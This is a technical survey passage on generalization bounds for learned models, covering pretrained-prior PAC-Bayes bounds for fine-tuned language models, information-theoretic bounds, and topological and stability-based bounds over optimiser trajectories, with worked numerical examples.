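A pretrained language model can serve as the centre of a prior, so that the bound's complexity term depends only on what fine-tuning changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this for the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where a program can check the answers. They first fine-tune a teacher without limiting its complexity. They then train a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and round each of these to one of five values. The complexity term grows with the number of bits needed to describe the student's update. The teacher and the trying of several learning rates on the training data add nothing to it, because the bound covers every update that the code can describe.

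Sampling complicates the analysis because the same model can give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Zhu and colleagues rewrite each sampled token as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise drawn independently of the model. They then treat the noise like additional data in the bound.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the main penalty was 7 to 8 points, equivalent to an update of roughly a kilobyte. Without the pretrained prior, counting all four billion parameters at four bits each would have given a penalty of about 11,000 points, making the bound vacuous.

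That prior has to be independent of the training problems. If the base model saw some of them during pretraining, which is a real risk with public datasets, the prior depends on the sample and the theorem no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues also note that their guarantee fails if the prompts in deployment come from a different distribution, and that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

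The prior matters just as much when the engineer optimises only the prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that bounds with an uninformative prior can be vacuous because there are so many possible prompts. Under a uniform prior over prompts of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the negative natural log of a prompt's probability is 345, and with 1,000 examples the bound adds 0.417 to the training error. If a language model serves as the prior and gives the prompt's tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/20, the negative log falls to 90 and the bound adds 0.216. With 100 examples, the bound is vacuous under the uniform prior and adds 0.68 under the language model prior.

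Pretraining itself needs no data-dependent prior, because there are so many tokens. Finzi and colleagues consider models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and count three bits of complexity for every parameter. In a typical case, their bound on the generalization gap is about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) Guessing at random from 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the bound is informative, though loose. It limits the expected loss when each next token is drawn afresh after the same preceding text, which is a weaker guarantee than good performance on new documents.

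The bound also holds only for a quantised and slightly smoothed version of the model, and the original could have a higher risk. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to earlier bounds for language models, such as one for LLaMA 2 that holds only for a copy with two bits per weight.

### Priors over whole hypothesis sets

So far the prior has covered single predictors. Dupuis and colleagues place it on hypothesis sets, so that the sample can choose a set and the learner can then choose any member. Let π be a distribution over hypothesis sets fixed in advance, and let ρ be the distribution from which the pipeline draws H_S after seeing the sample. For any number λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

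E_ρ[ sup over h in H_S of (R(h) − R̂_S(h)) ] ≤ E_ρ[ 2 Rad_S(H_S) ] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / λ + 9λ / (8m).

Here Rad_S(H_S) is the ordinary empirical Rademacher complexity of the chosen set H_S, with no union over other samples. For the memorising rule, this complexity is 0, but the KL divergence is infinite, so the bound is vacuous.

The proof applies the PAC-Bayes inequality to φ, which is λ times the difference between the largest gap in the set and 2 Rad_S. A set drawn from π doesn't depend on the sample, so the swapping step is valid for it, and φ is at most 0 on average. Changing one example changes the difference by at most 3/m, which gives the last term of the bound. The KL divergence then accounts for replacing π with ρ. The proof doesn't require a stability assumption.

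With the best λ, the last two terms combine to 3√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). For a KL divergence of 100 and m = 10,000, this is 0.215, about three times the figure for single predictors. But the best λ depends on the KL divergence, which the engineer may not know in advance. Dupuis and colleagues give a version that doesn't require choosing λ, with 6 in place of 3 and ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). They acknowledge that for a fixed hypothesis set, where the KL divergence is 0, this version's constants are worse than those of the textbook bound.

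A well-placed prior can keep the penalty for data dependence small. Suppose an engineer centres ten features, each with values between 0 and 1, before a fixed nonlinear step. Using the exact sample averages would give an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so the engineer adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each average. If the prior uses the same noise around a guess within 0.1 of each average, the KL divergence is at most 20, and the extra terms come to 0.102 with m = 10,000.

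The prior may also depend on the true distribution, even though the engineer doesn't know it. Foster and colleagues credit this idea to Catoni (2007). Suppose the prior centres the noise on the true averages. All ten sample averages are within 0.0195 of these with probability 99%, by Hoeffding's inequality, so the KL divergence is at most 0.76. The theorem, applied with the remaining 4% chance of failure, then adds 0.042 to the bound. The same terms would be 0.037 for a hypothesis set fixed in advance, so choosing the centre from the data adds only about 0.005. The engineer must still deploy the noisy centre, and the noise could raise the training error.

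The theorem above bounds the average gap over the random sets the pipeline might draw. An engineer who draws one noisy centre and keeps it needs the single-draw version, which bounds the gap of the set actually drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. It replaces KL(ρ‖π) with ln(ρ(H_S)/π(H_S)), the logarithm of the ratio between the drawn set's probability under the posterior and under the prior (or between its densities, for continuous distributions). If the prior and posterior have equal normal noise and the KL divergence is 100, this logarithm has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14 across draws.

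In its KL form, the averaged theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so the engineer can adjust ρ after seeing the sample. For a single draw, the rule that turns samples into posteriors must be fixed beforehand, and Dupuis and colleagues know of no version that holds for all posteriors at once.

If the sample picks one of finitely many sets, a uniform prior gives the same penalty as listing the sets in advance. For ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the penalty is again 77. The random-set theorem is more useful when sets vary continuously or when a random training run produces them. The KL divergence is then hard to compute, because π and ρ are distributions over everything the run could produce. Leroux and colleagues call this term intractable for practical optimisers.

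### Mutual information

Choosing a prior raises the question of which one is best. If we average the KL divergence over samples, the best fixed prior is the average of all the posteriors that the learner could produce. The resulting value is the mutual information I(h_S; S), which measures how much the output reveals about the sample. Russo and Zou (2016) and Xu and Raginsky (2017) used it to bound the average gap. For losses between 0 and 1,

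E[R(h_S) − R̂_S(h_S)] ≤ √( I(h_S; S) / 2m ).

With a mutual information of 100 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.071. In *The Method of Gaps*, Perlaza and Zou (2024) distinguish guarantees like this one, which hold in expectation, from PAC-Bayes guarantees, which hold with high probability. An engineer with one sample needs a high-probability guarantee, as the earlier example of the learner that memorises on every other count showed.

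Sachs and colleagues point out that mutual information can be infinite. It is infinite for the memorising rule, because the rule's output reveals every training input to unlimited precision. That rule's gap is 1, so a vacuous bound is correct. But the mutual information is also infinite for two rules with small gaps: the variant that errs only at points 0.001 to the right of training inputs, and the filter that flags messages longer than the sample average.

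Adding noise to the threshold helps here too. If lengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average of 1,000 of them has a variance of 0.000083. Normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 then reduces the mutual information from infinity to at most 0.30, which bounds the average gap by 0.012.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) avoid infinite values by fixing the double sample first, so that only the random signs of the swapping step remain unknown. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures how much the learner's output reveals about those signs to someone who already knows all 2m examples. Each of the m signs has two equally likely values, so the CMI is at most m ln 2. The bound on the average gap is √(2 CMI / m).

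The memorising rule reaches the maximum because its output is right on one example of each pair and wrong on the other, which reveals every sign. The bound is therefore √(2 ln 2) = 1.18 for every m, which is vacuous, as it should be. The harmless variant also reveals every sign, through the places where it answers 0, so it gets the same bound even though its gap is 0. The proof uses only the output's losses on the 2m examples, so this can be fixed by counting only what those losses reveal. The memorising rule's bound then stays the same, since its losses still reveal every sign, while the variant's bound falls to 0 because its loss is 0 on every example.

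If 20 of 10,000 examples determine the predictor, the earlier limit of k ln(2m) gives a CMI of at most 198 and a bound of 0.199 on the average gap. The direct compression argument gave a bound of 0.086, with 95% confidence.

An engineer can't compute the CMI from one training run, because it depends on what the learner would have produced under other signs. As with Rad◇, estimating it takes a second labelled sample, which the engineer could use to test the predictor directly. Bazinet and colleagues add that CMI bounds either hold only on average or limit the error on the other half of the double sample instead of the true risk.

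According to Sachs and colleagues, Haghifam and colleagues (2022) showed that existing information-theoretic methods cannot give minimax rates for gradient descent in convex optimisation, although stability arguments do. Minimax rates are the fastest rates at which error can fall on the hardest problems of a given kind. Adding normal noise to the final weights, the usual way to make the information finite, doesn't solve this problem. Perlaza and Zou instead derive exact formulas for the average gap in terms of information measures, but they intend these for understanding the gap, not computing it.

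## Bounding every model an optimiser visits during training

An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's weights thousands of times, and engineers usually deploy only one of the resulting models. We can take H_S to be the set of all models that a training run visits from some step onwards. This set is far smaller than the set of all networks with the same architecture.

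A uniform bound over all the models visited during training holds even if the data are used to choose the stopping step. Dupuis and colleagues point out that the usual bounds on the last model don't allow this. Suppose a run has 100 steps. On every sample, 99 of the models have a risk of 0.10 and a training error close to it, and one model memorises the sample, with a training error of 0 and a risk of 1. Across samples, the memorising model is equally likely to appear at any step. At any fixed step, the gap between risk and training error therefore averages only about 0.01 over samples, but an engineer who stops where the training error is lowest gets the memorising model every time. A bound on the largest gap in the run has to account for that model.

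Leroux and colleagues also argue that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, which is more than Nagarajan and Kolter proved.

### How much complexity a run has

Nearly all these bounds follow the template given earlier, with one term for the complexity of H_S and one for its dependence on S. The complexity term is small even without using the geometry of H_S. Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity of T hypotheses to √(2 ln T / m). With m = 10,000, twice this limit is 0.083 for 5,000 models and 0.093 for 50,000.

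Most research on training runs has nevertheless tried to refine the complexity term, because counting models treats 5,000 nearly identical ones the same as 5,000 unrelated ones. The count is also infinite for a run in continuous time, which is how theorists often model SGD.

The *box-counting dimension* handles runs with infinitely many models. Let N(r) be the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover the run. If N(r) grows like r^(−D) as r shrinks, the dimension is D. A line segment has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, however many weights the surrounding space has. If the loss changes no faster than the weights, one model per ball approximates the loss of every model in that ball to within r. Setting r = 1/√m gives about m^(D/2) such models, so D takes the place of the VC dimension.

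Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, modelled SGD as a continuous random process with occasional large jumps. They used the Hausdorff dimension, which equals the box-counting dimension for sufficiently regular sets. In their model it is at most 2, and it falls as large jumps become more common. For image networks with 4 to 19 layers, the estimated dimension rose with the generalization gap, and the smallest network had both the largest dimension and the largest gap. Some estimates were above 2, which the model rules out and Şimşekli and colleagues attribute to the estimator. (The version published in 2020 has a mistake in the main theorem for data-dependent runs, which they have since corrected.)

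Their bounds assume that the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* removes this assumption by measuring the distance between two models as the average difference between their losses on the training examples. Two networks with very different weights are then close if they do equally well on each example.

But a real run has finitely many steps, and any finite set has dimension 0. The number of balls needed to cover the set stops growing once the balls are smaller than the distance between the two closest models. Joining successive models by straight lines doesn't help, because the resulting path has dimension 1 for every run.

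### Tree length and positive magnitude

In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) replaced dimensions with two measures that work for finite runs. Their setting allows the first and last steps of the run to depend on the data.

The first measure uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest way to connect all the visited models by straight edges. One adds up the lengths of its edges, sometimes after raising each to a power. Four models at positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a line have edges of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the sum is 1. Tightly clustered models add almost nothing, and the order of the visits doesn't matter. If E is the sum and the loss changes no faster than the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the run has a gap of at most

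2√(2 ln(1 + 4√m E) / m) + 2/√m + 3√((I + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where I measures the run's dependence on the sample.

The second measure, *positive magnitude*, is roughly the number of models that one can tell apart at a given resolution s. Each model b gets a weight v(b), chosen so that for every model a

Σ_b e^(−s × distance(a, b)) v(b) = 1.

The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For two models a distance d apart, it is 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 when d is much smaller than 1/s and close to 2 when d is much larger. In bigger sets some weights can be negative, and positive magnitude sums only the positive ones. The proof of the bound replaces each exponential with a larger quantity, which raises the sum only if the weights are positive.

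Neither measure can improve the bound much. With m = 10,000 and a tree length of 10, the first two terms of the tree bound add up to 0.101, which is more than the 0.083 from counting 5,000 models. A tree length of 0.1 reduces the sum to 0.075. By comparison, the last term is 0.037 if the run is independent of the sample and 0.215 if I = 100.

Researchers therefore defend these measures mainly by how well they track the gap in experiments. Andreeva and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers (image networks) and graph neural networks with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They ranked the runs by complexity and by gap, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The results below are for two of the networks, with distances based on the losses.

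| Measure | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | GraphSAGE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.61 | −0.35 |
| Tree length | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Positive magnitude | 0.85 | 0.59 |

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* also finds good correlations for image generators, though the results for tree length on MNIST are mixed.

That 2025 paper measures the gap in the generator's training loss, since there is no classification error to compare.

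A correlation across settings can arise because learning rate and batch size affect both quantities. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found this confounding for fractal dimension, which also failed to predict the gap for models trained from poor starting weights. Andreeva and colleagues partly address the problem by varying one setting at a time. When only the batch size changed, the coefficient for the transformer in the table was −0.67 for fractal dimension and 0.67 for tree length. Tree length is therefore the better diagnostic, but a guarantee also requires a value for I.

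### The term nobody can compute

In the tree bound, I is the *total mutual information* between the sample and the run. Any event that involves both has one probability when the run used that sample and another when the run used an independent one. I is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all events.

Like ordinary mutual information, this can be infinite. Suppose the features are continuous and SGD trains a linear filter from zero weights, one message at a time. The first update moves the weights along the feature vector of a training message. A run on an unrelated sample would move them along that vector with probability 0, so the ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous, even if the filter generalizes well.

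Rounding the weights can make the term finite, but it is still intractable for the optimisers SGD and Adam, as is the KL divergence between distributions over hypothesis sets. Computing the term requires a distribution from which one training run is only a single draw. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for estimating it, and a run of a large network can involve billions of numbers.

Langevin dynamics is an exception because it adds normal noise to the weights at every step. Dupuis and colleagues use their random-set theorem to bound the average of the largest gap in a run, with a data-dependence term that grows with the squared lengths of the gradients. The squared lengths come from comparing the run with one that adds the same noise but ignores the data. A step of size η, with gradient length g and noise of standard deviation τ per weight, adds η²g²/(2τ²) to the KL divergence between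 the two runs.

The noise this requires can be much larger than the gradient steps. Suppose a run takes 5,000 steps of size 0.0001 with gradients of length 1. Keeping the KL divergence at 100 requires τ = 0.0005. In a network with 1.2 million weights, the noise in one step then has a length of about 0.55, more than 5,000 times the length of the gradient step.

### Replacing the information term with stability

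Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with random set stability, the version of hypothesis set stability that averages over an algorithm's random choices. Write β_avg for its parameter. Take two samples that differ in J examples, run the optimiser on both with the same random seed, and pick any model from the first run by any rule. The second run must contain a partner whose loss on any given point differs by at most Jβ_avg, on average over seeds. (Leroux and colleagues call this trajectory stability.)

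The main lemma divides the m examples into blocks of size J. It states that

E[ sup over h in H_S of (R(h) − R̂_S(h)) ] ≤ 2 E[Rad_J(H_S)] + 2Jβ_avg,

where Rad_J(H_S) is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the run, measured on J fresh examples.

The proof starts with the model in H_S that has the largest gap. For each block, it replaces the J examples with new ones and reruns the optimiser with the same seed. The chosen model has a partner in the new run. Switching to the partner changes the average loss on the block and the risk by at most Jβ_avg each, which gives the term 2Jβ_avg. The new run never used the original block, so those J examples are fresh data for it. Exchanging them with ghost examples doesn't change the run, so the standard symmetrization argument applies. Averaging over the blocks gives the lemma.

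The two extreme block sizes give familiar results. If the set contains only one model, its complexity is 0, and J = 1 gives a bound of 2β_avg, twice the usual stability bound. If the set is fixed, β_avg is 0, and J = m gives the usual bound on the average gap, 2 Rad_m(H). The memorising rule has β_avg = 1, so its bound is at least 2 for every J.

Between the extremes, larger blocks reduce the complexity term but increase the stability term. For a run of T models, Massart's lemma turns the bound into

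2√(2 ln T / J) + 2Jβ_avg.

With T = 500 and β_avg = 0.000216, a value from their experiments, the terms are as follows.

| Block size J | Complexity term | Stability term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.05 | 0.0004 | 7.05 (vacuous) |
| 125 | 0.631 | 0.054 | 0.685 |
| 400 | 0.353 | 0.173 | 0.525 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 2.16 | 2.26 (vacuous) |

The best J is (ln T / 2)^(1/3) β_avg^(−2/3), which makes the bound 3(4β_avg ln T)^(1/3). Even if β_avg falls like 1/m, the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Tuci and colleagues accept this slower rate because it lets them avoid a term that can be infinite.

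The lemma also bounds only the gap averaged over samples and seeds. Tuci and colleagues derive versions with box-counting dimension, tree length and positive magnitude, but only for ordinary distances between weights. It isn't enough for models to have similar losses on the training sample, because the lemma measures complexity on fresh examples. The survey by Leroux and colleagues states the dimension result for the loss-based distance, which the original proof doesn't cover.

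### What one can prove about β_avg

Tuci and colleagues show that β_avg is at most the sum of the individual steps' stability parameters, if the loss changes no faster than the weights. For SGD on smooth convex losses, each parameter grows in proportion to the step number, so the sum over T steps grows like T²/m. With 500 steps of size 0.01, one example per step and m = 50,000, the sum is 0.05, and the bound is vacuous.

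A more direct argument gives a tighter bound in this case. The limit on the distance between the two runs never decreases, so its value at the last step holds for every earlier step too. This gives β_avg = 0.0002 and a bound of 0.51. But the run uses at most 500 of the 50,000 examples, so the engineer can test all 500 models on the unused examples. By a union bound, with 95% confidence, every model's true error is then at most 0.010 above its measured error.

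For non-convex losses, the proof covers SGD only if the step sizes shrink at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the step number. With 500 steps, m = 50,000 and the constants in the formula set to 1, the proven value of β_avg is at least 0.04, which again makes the bound vacuous. Tuci and colleagues used Adam in their experiments. They prove no value of β_avg for Adam, so they estimated it from training runs.

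### The experiments

They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a GraphSAGE network on MNIST images converted to graphs, then fine-tuned each for 500 steps on new examples. To estimate β_avg, they replaced 50 training examples, repeated the fine-tuning with the same seed, and found the model in the first run that was furthest from its closest match in the second. They averaged the results over five seeds.

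The January 2026 revision of the paper reports the following figures for batches of 64 examples. The last column uses the best J, ignoring the minor requirement that J divide m.

| Network | Learning rate | Largest measured gap | Reported bound | Bound with the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 10.24% | 104.43% | 68% |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 7.16% | 68.47% | 53% |
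| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 5.48% | 75.63% | 56% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 4.60% | 47.79% | 35% |

The reported bounds are larger than necessary because of a slip in the appendix. Its formula for the best J divides by the cube root of ln T instead of multiplying by it, so the blocks are too small. With the right block size, the transformer's bound at the higher learning rate is no longer vacuous. (The learning rates are those in the paper's table. Its text gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.)

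The bounds are roughly ten times the measured gaps, and they fall when the estimated β_avg falls. Tuci and colleagues call them reasonably tight, since earlier estimates for single models were also off by a factor of 10 to 100. The bounds are calculated from the number of models, 500, instead of the topological measures, because evaluating those measures would have required computationally intensive estimates of how fast the loss changes with the weights.

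The estimates of β_avg are the weakest part of the evidence. Tuci and colleagues compared losses on 500 held-out points and, according to the appendix, 500 training examples. They acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic, because the definition covers every possible point. The published algorithm also averages the differences over the points instead of taking the largest. For the transformer at the lower learning rate, the estimate means that partners disagreed on about 1% of points after 50 replacements, but β_avg must bound how often they disagree at the worst point. Five seeds are too few to rule out a point where partners disagree for more than 7.5% of seeds, which would put β_avg above 0.0015 and make even the bound with the best J vacuous.

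The algorithm also leaves the newly inserted examples out of the comparison, which can make the bound too small. Two memorising rules from samples that differ in 50 examples are both right on every example the samples share and both wrong on every input that neither contains, so they disagree only on the replaced examples. If the comparison leaves those out, the estimate of β_avg and the bound are both 0, although the true gap is 1.

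An engineer with 500 labelled held-out points can instead test all 500 models on them. By a union bound, with 95% confidence, every model's true error is at most its measured error plus 0.096, so the bound holds whichever stopping step the engineer chooses.
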